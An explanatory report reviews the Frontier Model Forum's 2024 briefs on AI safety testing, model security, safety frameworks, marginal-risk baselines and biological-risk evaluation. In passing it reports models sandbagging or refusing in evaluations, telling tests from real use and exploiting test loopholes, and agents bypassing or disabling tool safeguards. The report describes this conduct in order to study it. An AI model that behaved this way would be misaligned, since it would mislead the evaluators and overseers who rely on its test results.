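# The Frontier Model Forum's briefs on AI safety evaluations and safety frameworks, July to December 2024

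## What is the Frontier Model Forum, and what did it publish in the second half of 2024?

The Frontier Model Forum (the Forum) is a non-profit through which six large AI developers work out common safety practices for their most advanced models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Between July and December 2024, the Forum published six issue briefs, short papers recording what its members could so far agree on about testing AI models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft, using them in cyber defence and writing company safety policies. The briefs are not binding, even on members, but they came out while US officials were drafting guidance on some of the same subjects and the companies faced a public deadline for their safety policies.

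### The organisation and its working method

The founders announced the Forum jointly on 26 July 2023. OpenAI's copy of the announcement, *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), lists four aims: safety research, best practices, sharing knowledge with governments and others, and support for useful applications such as early cancer detection. The Forum's current statement of purpose, *Our mission*, includes only the first three. The Forum now concentrates on large-scale risks to public safety and security, chiefly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and advanced cyberattacks.

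The Forum has also changed its definition of a "frontier" model. The founders meant models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models", which, read literally, excludes every existing model. The Forum now counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms, on standard benchmarks or on tests of high-risk capabilities, all other models that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. It loosened the wording so that more companies could take part, but it has admitted nobody since Amazon and Meta. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* sets fairly demanding conditions. An applicant must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale, that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release, and that it supports outside research. It must also commit to at least three years of financial support.

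Member fees pay for the Forum's work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, which is small by the industry's standards. The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for trade associations, not a charity. Chris Meserole, its first executive director, joined in October 2023 from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, where he ran the programme on AI and emerging technology. An operating board with one representative from each member company oversees him. Four of the six board members listed in the annual report have job titles in policy or public and global affairs.

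The founders also promised an advisory board with a range of outside perspectives. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* repeated the promise, and a September 2024 version of the Forum's *Our mission* still described the board in the future tense. The current version mentions only the director and the operating board. This is relevant to a concern raised when the Forum launched. Confino (2023), writing in *Fortune*, quoted an outside commentator, Fagan, who thought policymakers had to make sure that industry input did not lead to weak rules "virtually co-written by the industry players" that would profit from them.

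The briefs vary in how much outside input they draw on. For its work on evaluations, the Forum used workshops and interviews with experts inside and outside the member companies. For biology, it also convened a working group that met every two months and included external biosafety specialists. The first security brief drew on a narrower range of sources, mainly documents that member companies had already published and discussions with their own security staff, with outside comment "where possible". In each case, the people describing good practice are largely describing their own. They have knowledge that outsiders lack, but the briefs are also less likely to include a practice that only one member follows or that several members would find burdensome.

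### The Seoul commitments and the Paris deadline

On 21 May 2024, the day after Amazon and Meta joined the Forum, the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that 16 companies, including all six Forum members, had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments). The signatories promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024), due in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which capabilities or risks trigger which protective measures.

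The commitments are voluntary, but some are quite specific. Each company was to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable unless reduced, explain how it had chosen them, and say what it would do if a model reached one. If no available measure could keep the risk below the threshold, the company promised not to develop or deploy the model. The text is much looser on method. A company could define its thresholds by what a model can do, by estimates of risk, by the safeguards in place or by the setting in which people use the model. The signatories also undertook to contribute to "emerging best practice" and take it into account, with no indication of who would decide what that was.

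*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, published by the research organisation METR in August 2024, lists three companies that had released detailed policies before the Seoul summit: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Forum's other three members, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, had about nine months between signing the commitments in Seoul and the Paris summit to produce theirs. The Forum published its brief on what a framework should contain three months before the Paris summit.

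All six had kept their promise by April 2025, when the Frontier Model Forum listed 12 developers with published frameworks, including its own members. Two of the 12, Magic and NVIDIA, were not among the original signatories. Six original signatories were not on the list: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

### Five terms

The Seoul commitments refer throughout to "models and systems", and the briefs depend on the same distinction. Suppose a supermarket puts a chatbot in its app to answer questions about cleaning products. The *model* is the trained network that produces the text. The *system* is the whole product, made up of the model, the supermarket's instructions to it, the filters on questions and answers, and the app.

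A *threat model* describes who might cause harm, by what route and with what resources. Here, that might be a teenager with no training in chemistry who wants to make a poisonous gas from household cleaners. A *safety evaluation* is a test that measures something relevant to that danger. Testers might ask the chatbot fifty questions about mixing cleaners and have a chemist grade how much the answers would help. A *safeguard*, or mitigation, is anything that lowers the risk, such as training the model to refuse those questions or adding a filter that blocks the replies.

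The same fifty questions can give opposite results for the model and the system, because the model may answer all of them while a filter in the system blocks every answer. A test score therefore means little unless readers know whether the testers evaluated the model or the system.

### Nine publications in six months

The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* has nine entries for July to December 2024: the six briefs, two comments and a progress update. The comments went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, and to the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), which is part of NIST.

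| Date in 2024 | Kind | Title | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July | Issue brief | *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* | How to design and interpret safety tests |
| 31 July | Issue brief | *Foundational Security Practices* | Protecting models from theft and tampering |
| 29 August | Progress update | *Advancing Frontier AI Safety in 2024 and Beyond* | The Forum's programme of work |
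| 9 September | Comment to NIST | *Response to Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Models* | NIST guidance on the misuse of AI models |
| 8 November | Issue brief | *Components of Safety Frameworks* | What a company's safety framework should contain |
| 22 November | Issue brief | *AI for Cyber Defense* | How defenders can use advanced AI |
| 3 December | Comment to US AISI | *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* | Risks from AI models in chemistry and biology |
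| 20 December | Issue brief | *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* | Kinds of safety test before release |
| 20 December | Issue brief | *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* | Kinds of test for biological risk |

According to its August update, the Frontier Model Forum had organized this work into five workstreams. Three covered particular dangers: biology, cyber and security. The cyber group studied how AI models might help or harm other people's computer security, while the security group studied how to protect the models themselves. The remaining two workstreams covered the general questions of how to run safety evaluations and what belongs in a safety framework. The Forum explicitly tied the framework group to the Paris deadline and said it would publish any common elements its members could find. On evaluations, it said testers lacked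 guidance on decisions such as how much testing is enough and how much of a test's methods and data to disclose.

The update also covers the AI Safety Fund, which has more than $10 million for outside research, mainly on new ways to test models for dangerous capabilities. The four founding companies paid into it alongside the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. In 2024 the Forum stressed that a separate body, Meridian, administered the money independently. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has run the fund directly since then, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025.

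The Forum wrote that its goal in dealing with the public and policymakers was "to inform and educate, not to lobby". It has kept to that formula, but informing and lobbying are hard to separate. In *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, Meserole (2026) undertook to "refrain from advocating or lobbying for specific policy measures". He then advised policymakers to strengthen the existing channels for sharing information about AI threats rather than create new ones. The Forum runs one of those channels, under an agreement its members signed in March 2025. Even if this advice is not lobbying in the legal sense, it can be read as a policy preference. The same caution applies to the briefs, where a description of current company practice can easily become a recommendation that regulators ask for no more.

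### The two security briefs

The Frontier Model Forum's first security brief, *Foundational Security Practices*, covers the protection of models, especially their weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained network. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the company's filters. Most of the advice would be familiar to a bank's security department. The brief advises companies to layer their defences so that one failure does not expose everything, give each employee and program the least access that the work requires, and require two or more administrators to act together on critical operations. It also advises them to encrypt weights in storage and in transit, hire people to attack their own systems, and watch for threats from their own staff. The Seoul signatories had already promised to invest in "insider threat safeguards". The brief has no scale for matching protection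 to the danger of the model or the skill of the thief, and the Forum cautioned that its recommendations might not suit every firm. It offered the list as a baseline, wrote that frontier AI would need "a blend of existing and novel security approaches", and left the novel ones to later papers. Two years later, Meserole told Congress that new AI capabilities do "not demand novel security practices", although in the same testimony he described failures in AI agents that "traditional security approaches were never designed to handle".

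The second brief, *AI for Cyber Defense*, is for defenders rather than developers. It lists jobs that advanced AI could do for a security team: sorting and routing alerts, answering plain-language questions about an incident, finding and fixing flaws in code, following public sources for signs of new threats, and running training exercises. There is some evidence for these uses, but not much, and two of the stronger examples come from member companies. A Google team's AI agent had found a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and a randomised trial by Microsoft researchers had found that security staff with access to general-purpose AI resolved incidents faster. The Forum also listed limits, including false alarms and missed threats, attackers who manipulate the AI itself, decisions that nobody can explain, and the cost of computing. Its remedies include human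 oversight of the most critical work to address false alarms and missed threats, and smaller models where computing power is short. In automated jobs such as sorting alerts, the Forum left the important decisions to people. An AI might propose withdrawing an employee's access to a system, but a person would verify the change before it took effect. The Forum accepted full automation in some cases, provided that a human could still oversee the result, and advised against using AI at all for tasks that demand perfect accuracy.

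None of the six briefs was mainly about AI-assisted cyberattacks. The Forum filled this gap in February 2026 with *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), which identified two warning points common to most company frameworks. One is a model that greatly helps people with little expertise to mount sophisticated attacks, and the other is an AI system that can carry out an attack from start to finish on its own. In November 2026, the Forum added a scale for rating how serious a given bypass of a model's cyber safeguards is, as Ferreira reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026). The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* invited comments until 21 December.

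## How did the Forum say frontier AI should be tested for safety?

Two of the Frontier Model Forum's six briefs deal with safety testing in general. *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* (July 2024) gives six recommendations to people who design, run and publish tests. *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* (December 2024) sorts tests by type. Neither brief sets a pass mark or a minimum amount of testing. In July the Forum acknowledged that the measurement of AI safety was immature and that researchers had little scientific consensus to draw on.

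### The six practices

The July brief first recommended involving domain experts from the design of a test to the interpretation of its results, because a test based on a wrong idea of how an attack works will measure the wrong thing. For example, a chatbot might describe a poison accurately without helping a poisoner whose main difficulty is getting the ingredients. Where scientists disagree about a risk, the Forum asked for a range of views and an open discussion of the test's design, including what to compare the model with.

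The Forum also said testers should examine both the model alone and the whole system, which includes filters and other safeguards. Comparing the two results shows how much difference the safeguards make. The Forum called a test of the whole system the most faithful measure of a product's safety, because users rarely have access to the model alone. That reasoning does not apply to a company that publishes its model's weights, since anyone can then run the model without the filters.

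The third practice is to consider *marginal risk*, the risk a system adds beyond that of other available tools. For example, a chatbot and a search engine may both explain how to make explosives, so the Forum suggested measuring how much high-risk information the chatbot supplies beyond what web search offers. The Forum preferred absolute risk in some other cases, such as when a system is biased against some of its users, because that bias matters even if a rival product is worse.

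*Prompt sensitivity* means that small changes in wording can change a model's answer. The Forum gave the example of asking how to make an explosive device versus how to make homemade fireworks. A tester who tried only the first question might record a refusal and miss the answer to the second. The Forum suggested using several kinds of prompt for each task, perhaps generated by software, but did not say how many.

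The Forum also advised testing under both intended use and attack. Tests that imitate ordinary customers, who don't try to trick a chatbot, will miss what a determined attacker could extract. Testing only with attacks will miss cases where the chatbot gives a well-meaning customer dangerous advice, such as about bleach. The two kinds of test need different methods and skills.

The Forum proposed a compromise on disclosure, which was to publish some of a test's questions and hide the rest. Publishing a test lets outsiders reproduce it and judge whether its results mean what the company claims. But it can also spread dangerous information, help unscrupulous developers game the test, and put the questions into the training data of future models. Hiding some questions also helps detect this kind of exposure, because a model that does much better on the published questions than on similar hidden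 ones has probably seen the published ones in training. Outsiders still have to trust the company about the hidden questions unless someone independent can inspect them, and the Forum's brief doesn't recommend who that should be.

### Three methods and three objectives

The December taxonomy classifies tests by method and by objective. It lists three methods:

- A *benchmark* is a standard set of tasks with fixed scoring, which lets testers compare models with one another and over time. Software usually runs it.
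- *Red-teaming* is a structured search for flaws in which people, or sometimes programs, act as attackers. It is good at finding dangers that nobody had thought to put in a benchmark. Testers can then measure more systematically how common those flaws are.
- A *controlled trial* divides human participants into a group with access to an AI system and a group without it. It measures what people can do with the AI, while the other two methods measure the AI itself.

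The objectives are also three: maximal capability evaluations, safeguard evaluations and uplift studies. The Forum compared only the first two in detail.

| | Maximal capability evaluation | Safeguard evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find the upper limit of a harmful capability and decide which safeguards the model needs | Find what harmful capability remains and guide decisions on release and further safeguards |
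| Timing | Usually after the model has learned to follow instructions and before developers add safeguards | After developers add safeguards, and again when they change the training data, safeguards or tools, or build the model into a larger system |
| Tools | Everything relevant to the threat, including extra training (fine-tuning), carefully written prompts and added software | Mainly carefully written prompts |

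The name "maximal" is slightly misleading, because the Forum told testers to imagine a particular attacker rather than one with unlimited resources. The attacker might, for example, have stolen the weights but lack the computing power to retrain the model. This keeps the test realistic, but the accuracy of the "upper limit" then depends on how well testers have guessed what the attacker can do.

The short list of tools for safeguard evaluations is a more serious weakness, because attackers do not always limit themselves to prompts. Four months later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) noted that even people with few resources could draw out a model's hidden abilities through basic fine-tuning. A safeguard that withstands every prompt may therefore fail against a customer the company allows to fine-tune the model.

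Uplift studies fit awkwardly into the list of objectives. The other two objectives differ in whether safeguards are in place, but an uplift study can be done with or without safeguards. It differs from the others in its method, which the Forum says is typically a controlled trial. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide for developers, classifies tests more neatly by how much of the task the model does. It puts tests of fully autonomous AI systems in one group and uplift studies, where a person works with the AI, in the other.

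### What a small uplift study can show

An invented example with a harmless task shows how uplift studies work and how little a small one can establish. A hundred volunteers who have never repaired a bicycle try to adjust the rear gears on one. The testers randomly give 50 of them an AI model and the other 50 only web search. Thirty people (60%) succeed with AI and 20 (40%) with web search, so the measured uplift is 20 percentage points.

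Some of that difference may be luck, because the draw could have put more handy people in one group. Statisticians allow for this with the standard error of the difference:

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 50) ≈ 0.098, or 9.8 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the result, here from about 1 point to about 39. The AI may have made almost no difference or nearly doubled the success rate. If one fewer person in the AI group had succeeded, the interval would have included zero. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many people, and measuring the uplift to within 5 points either way would take about 1,500 people.

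In its April 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum warned that a study may find no uplift simply because it was too small. A laboratory study can also overstate uplift, because its organisers give participants a clear goal, equipment and materials, all of which a real attacker would have to find. The Forum called such studies "extremely resource intensive" and doubted that running one for every model would be feasible or even informative. It suggested occasional studies of the general state of the technology, whose results developers could apply to representative models.

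### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

The result of an uplift study also depends on what the control group may use. Suppose 40% of people can complete the bicycle task with web search alone, and four successive AI models raise the figure to 48%, 56%, 64% and 72%. A company that compares each model with the one before and accepts any increase below 10 percentage points will approve all four, even though the last model adds 32 points compared with web search.

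The July brief's example uses web search as the baseline, but its general advice is to compare a system with "other applications", which could include other AI models. The web search baseline has also changed, since search engines now show AI-written answers above their links.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* had noted this difficulty in June 2024, before the brief appeared. It generally favours using marginal risk for dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, but points out that for many risks it is unclear whether the baseline should include current AI systems, and if so, whose. If companies also included the models they expected competitors to release, each might act recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

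Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, called the two alternatives pre-AI and post-AI baselines. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only 2023 technology. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen found that developers did not consistently specify which baseline they used, and warned that under a post-AI baseline every model could look safe while the combined risk became unacceptable.

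*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and warns of "exponential growth" in total risk, but that would happen only if the permitted increase were a share of the risk already there. If each release may add a fixed amount, as in the bicycle example, the total grows in a straight line. The paper's point about models with published weights is better supported. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, so a mistaken release stays in the baseline.

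The Forum accepted much of this criticism within a year. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes "risk creep", in which many small increases, none of them alarming alone, add up to a large one. But the Forum also gave arguments against a baseline fixed at one date: threats change for reasons unrelated to AI, and a careful company that held to an old standard could fall behind less careful ones. At that time Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its first assessment of a model, before safeguards, while Microsoft counted models with openly available weights among the existing tools. The Forum left the question open, but suggested as one solution that companies promise standards at least as strict as the current norm and share enough information for others to check. This would stop one company from having weaker standards than the rest, but it would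 not stop all of them from weakening their standards together.

The most disputed way to assess marginal risk is to compare a model with competitors' models. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found this comparison, stated or implied, in the safety frameworks of at least six companies, including all six members of the Forum. They consider marginal risk sensible in general and easier to measure than absolute risk, but they object to a company weakening its safeguards because a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones. They argue that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

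Anthropic and OpenAI respond that if a dangerous capability is already available elsewhere without protection, strict safeguards on a second model do little to protect the public. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its safeguards only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival developer. Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can meet this test, since it would have to judge both the abilities of a rival's model and safeguards that the rival may keep secret. They add that some harms grow with the number of users, and that two models with different strengths may be more dangerous together than either alone.

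*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, rejects the whole concept of marginal risk, arguing that it has become a way to justify unacceptable risks. The post reasons that with three to ten frontier developers, the marginal risk from one of them should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A commenter disagreed, using the example of three developers that each have an independent 80% risk of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then 99.2%, and removing one developer lowers it to 96%. The commenter's arithmetic is right, but the example also strengthens the case against relying on marginal risk, because each developer could truthfully report that it added only about 3 percentage points to the risk of a near-certain disaster.

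Comparing a model with today's best alternatives shows whether withholding that one model would help, while comparing it with a world before modern AI shows how much danger AI has added in total. A company could report both comparisons, but many evaluations do neither well. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which defends marginal risk as a way to judge models with published weights, concedes that most current evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools.

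### The comment to NIST

The Forum took its advice to the US government within six weeks. In July 2024, US AISI had released the first draft of NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (U.S. AI Safety Institute, 2024), which gives voluntary guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful general-purpose models. In its comment of 9 September, the Frontier Model Forum (2024) praised the draft and asked for four clarifications. It cited the July brief in support of the three on marginal risk, disclosure, and models and systems. For the fourth, on expertise, it relied on its experience of bringing specialists together. US AISI's second draft, released in January 2025, meets some of the requests more fully than others.

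The clearest change in US AISI's second draft is its use of the term "marginal risk", which the Forum wanted. The term appears in the statement of scope and in the advice on risk assessment. The first draft already told developers to compare a model's help to an attacker with alternatives "such as other machine learning models and digital tools", but it did not use the term, and the Forum asked whether this was a marginal-risk approach. The second draft keeps existing models in the baseline, which is the kind of baseline that critics fear most.

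The Forum asked who counts as an expert, and suggested virologists, microbiologists and others with laboratory experience for biological threats. The second draft calls for relevant experts in the design of tests and for subject specialists in chemical and biological scenarios, but its glossary doesn't define relevant expertise. US AISI also softened a related passage that the Forum had not mentioned. In the first draft, US AISI told developers to rely on red teams of outside experts with meaningful independence from the company, but in the second it made independence one of several factors to consider.

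The Forum asked for a stronger warning about publishing too much. Both drafts limit publication to what a company can reveal without endangering public safety, and both ask for only a representative subset of the test data in a company's records. The second draft adds that a company may need to limit who sees sensitive details, for example to national security authorities. It also tells readers to weigh the benefits of openness against the dangers of exposing sensitive information.

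US AISI did not add the formal distinction between models and systems that the Forum had requested, and the glossary still does not separate them. But it did add a recommendation to test a model without safeguards, with safeguards, and as part of a larger product, which closely matches the July brief.

These similarities do not show that the Forum caused the changes. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) credits comments from more than 70 experts in industry, universities and civil society, and lists the emphasis on marginal risk among the main updates without attributing it to anyone. US AISI also had a precedent from another agency in the same government department. The Forum itself pointed out that the National Telecommunications and Information Administration had already defined marginal risk in a report on models with published weights.

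Comments on the second draft closed on 15 March 2025. NIST's notice gives no date for a final version, but NIST last updated that page in February 2025, so it doesn't cover later events. The draft was partly based on an executive order that President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, five days after the draft's release.

### How much testing, and how often?

In December 2024 the Forum promised further briefs "soon" on related topics such as the depth and frequency of testing. It covered both in *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a much longer technical report dated 22 April 2025. The Forum listed US AISI's draft among the report's sources, so by then the two organizations were influencing each other.

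The report describes three kinds of assessment, which differ in depth. A *relative capability assessment* compares a new model with an older one, mostly through automated benchmarks, and takes days. A *bottleneck assessment* tests the model for a specific skill that experts think attackers lack and would need to cause serious harm. It takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the results are worrying. A *threat simulation* follows a large part of an attack from start to finish, for instance by having beginners attempt a safe imitation with and without the model. Developers can stop at the least intensive assessment that gives convincing evidence of low risk.

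This saves effort, but it means the baseline for deciding when to test thoroughly moves with each new model. If a model still seems far from a dangerous level, the report allows modest improvements over its predecessor without deeper testing, and several of these can add up to a large one. As a partial answer, the Forum said that many developers may choose in advance a rise in performance or a period of time that will trigger thorough testing, whatever the benchmarks show. It didn't recommend a figure for either.

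The Forum's advice on how often to test was also flexible. It said developers should test earlier and more thoroughly when they expect a large jump in ability, and should test early for abilities that could be dangerous even before release, such as the ability to deceive testers. Results may also become outdated, because users often find better ways to draw out a model's abilities in the months after its release. The Forum suggested leaving a margin for such improvements or setting a date for a new assessment.

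The April report also addresses a problem missing from both 2024 briefs. A model may score low because it lacks an ability, but it may also have refused to answer or deliberately done badly (sandbagging). The Forum advised testers to rule out refusal and sandbagging before trusting a low score. This has since become harder. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

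## How did the Forum classify tests for biological risk?

The Forum published *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* on 20 December 2024, the same day as its general taxonomy. The biology taxonomy classifies tests by method and by *domain*, the kind of ability tested. It uses the same three methods as the general taxonomy (benchmarks, red-teaming and controlled studies) and four domains specific to biology.

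### Four domains and six stages

The table gives the Frontier Model Forum's four domains, with an equivalent from baking for each.

| Domain | What the test measures | Equivalent in baking |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge | General facts and concepts | Saying what yeast does in dough |
| Scientific reasoning | Research tasks with several steps, such as reviewing papers or reading graphs | Comparing recipes and explaining why their results differ |
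| Hazardous biological knowledge | Detailed knowledge, including practical know-how, for a step in creating a biological threat | Knowing how to rescue a dough that has stopped rising |
| Automated processes | Carrying out steps independently, on a computer or in the physical world | Ordering the flour and running the bread machine |

The last domain differs from the others because it involves carrying out tasks as well as providing information. For example, a model might order the flour and start a bread machine instead of only explaining how to use one. This matters for risk because a person with good instructions still needs the skill, time and equipment to follow them.

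The Forum divided hazardous knowledge into six stages: *ideation* (forming and comparing ideas), *design*, *acquisition* of materials and equipment, *build*, *release* and *amplify*. *Amplify* covers ways to increase an attack's effect on society without changing its physical effect, such as a campaign to manipulate the public. The Forum credited several earlier schemes, including one from OpenAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's five stages as ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. The Forum combined magnification and formulation under *build* and added *design* and *amplify*.

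A test in any domain can also be a safeguard evaluation if testers run it after developers have added safeguards. *BioTIER* (2026), for example, presents a benchmark that measures whether models refuse risky biological requests. Whether the model has safeguards is in effect a third dimension, but the Forum did not treat it as one.

### Two harmless tests on the grid

Two of the tests in the brief's appendix, LAB-Bench and BioLP-bench, cover ordinary laboratory work. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes both and gives scores for 18 models. LAB-Bench has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on practical research skills, such as finding facts in papers and interpreting DNA sequences. BioLP-bench has 800 test cases based on laboratory procedures with deliberate mistakes, and the model must find the one that would make the experiment fail.

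LAB-Bench and BioLP-bench are both benchmarks. Most of LAB-Bench belongs under scientific reasoning, because the Forum's examples of reasoning include reviewing literature and interpreting graphs. In one part of it, ProtocolQA, the model has to say how to fix a procedure that has gone wrong, which is close to what BioLP-bench tests. Troubleshooting is also reasoning, but the Forum counted the know-how for troubleshooting a step as hazardous knowledge, mostly at the build stage. ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench therefore fit both domains. Neither belongs under automated processes, since the model only answers questions.

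The taxonomy sorts tests but does not rate their quality, and two versions of the same test in the same cell can give different results. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from the Virology Capabilities Test, in which models solve laboratory problems. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and its o3 model scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models on a harder version that requires all the correct answers. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier version had failed to detect a real improvement.

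The Forum also set no score at which developers should worry, and comparison with human experts does not provide a clear threshold. All 18 models in the Shanghai report beat the expert score of 60.5% on the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons. Even a small 7-billion-parameter model scored 73.5%. However, the expert score came from only two people. The best model scored 45.1% on BioLP-bench, against 38.4% for experts, and the best score on ProtocolQA was 76.9%, just below the experts' 79%. Shanghai AI Lab concluded only that it could not rule out that most of the models had reached its early-warning level for biological and chemical risk. A firmer conclusion would require detailed threat models and deeper tests.

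### The appendix of 18 sources

The brief's appendix lists 18 public documents that describe or mention biological safety tests, 15 of them from 2024 and three from 2023. The Forum labelled 12 as benchmarks, six as red-teaming and six as controlled studies. The labels add up to 24 because six documents have two each.

Much of the public evidence came from the companies themselves. Forum members produced nine of the 18 documents on the list and five of the six controlled studies, including OpenAI's early-warning study of 2024. RAND, a policy research organisation, produced the sixth. Benchmarks dominate the list, probably because software can run them repeatedly at low cost, while a controlled study needs many human participants.

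The numbers are only a rough guide to how much testing took place. A company's summary of a model's properties that mentions a test in passing counts as much as a full research paper. The list also includes Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, although *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) says that this work did not include biological threats. The Forum labelled the documents by method but not by domain, so the appendix does not show which domains had few tests.

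### What uplift studies found

RAND's study fits two of the Forum's methods, because teams acted as attackers and some of them had no AI model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) summarises the study, in which RAND randomly gave 15 teams either internet access alone or internet access and a language model, and asked them to plan a biological attack. The two groups' plans were similarly viable, with a p-value of 0.64, which means that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. However, with so few teams, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, and it tested models from the summer of 2023.

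Gupta and colleagues, who work at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, ran a much larger study of an unreleased Amazon model. They invited more than 7,000 people, and 527 took part, writing plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Those in the biology part had taken at least one relevant college-level course but had no degree in the subject. One group planned with a search engine on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. Another group had only the search engine, and a third had the model from the start. Experts graded the plans without knowing which participants had used the model.

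This design separates help with writing a new plan from help with improving an existing one. The researchers counted uplift as material only if both kinds of help produced a statistically significant gain of at least 10% of the scale on the same measure. By this rule, the model gave material uplift for radiological attacks but not for biological, chemical or nuclear ones. After Amazon added safeguards against the radiological risk, the researchers retested the model and it no longer exceeded the limits.

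The biological result is reassuring about this model and these beginners, but it has limits. Under the study's strict rule, a model that greatly helped people write plans but did not help them revise those plans would show no material uplift. Experts also rated the instructions in 19% of the biological plans written with the model as expert-level, above the study's 10% threshold. Nobody carried out the plans. For *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) interviewed people who had run uplift studies, many of whom doubted that researchers can learn much about real attacks from planning on paper. Laboratory studies have other problems because, for safety, participants must make a harmless substitute, and those in the control group may secretly use AI after hours.

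Developers have added safeguards before trials were conclusive. According to *BioTIER*, by July 2026 Anthropic had applied strong safeguards to Claude Opus 4.8 because there was evidence that it could plausibly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of biological weapon. Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro was above its alert level for such weapons but below its critical level, and took precautions. These assessments are consistent with Amazon's result because they concern other models, and a company can reasonably add safeguards before it has proof of uplift.

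### General models and specialised tools

The taxonomy covers only tests of large language models. Biologists also use specialised AI tools trained on biological data, for example to design proteins. In October 2024, US AISI asked for information about the safety of such tools. The Forum's *FMF Comment on US AISI RFI* (2024), dated 3 December, dealt mainly with what might happen when people combine these tools with general models.

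A language model might help a person use a specialised tool, or operate the tool itself, and the model and tool together might achieve something that neither could alone. A general model might also help someone gain unauthorised access to a restricted tool. The Forum wrote that experts had done "minimal threat modeling" of such combinations, and recommended benchmarks, red-teaming and controlled studies to measure them. It warned that an attacker with several AI models could face different main obstacles from an attacker with one. The comment divided the creation of a threat into four stages: design, build, test and release. Seventeen days later, the taxonomy listed six stages, none of them called "test".

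The taxonomy partly covers these combinations. Its design stage includes helping people use biological design tools, and a test in which the model operates a tool itself would come under automated processes. But the Forum did not return to the subject in detail until 31 July 2026, when it published *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*. By then its main concern was AI agents, which can plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision.

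The 2026 brief describes two dangers. Agents may enable people with less training to use biological tools by choosing the tools, preparing data for them and interpreting the results. They may also increase the harm skilled people could cause by helping them develop more advanced threats. The Forum cited a RAND assessment from June 2026 which found that agents could already perform initial steps in selecting and operating biological tools. It also cited recent experiments suggesting that safeguards inside a single tool are not enough, because an agent may bypass or disable them.

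The Forum recommended testing agents and tools together, including tests of whether an agent can rebuild a restricted tool from published papers. This is more specific than its 2024 advice, but it still listed reliable methods for such tests as future work, 20 months after asking the US government to support research on them.

### Threat models and outside users

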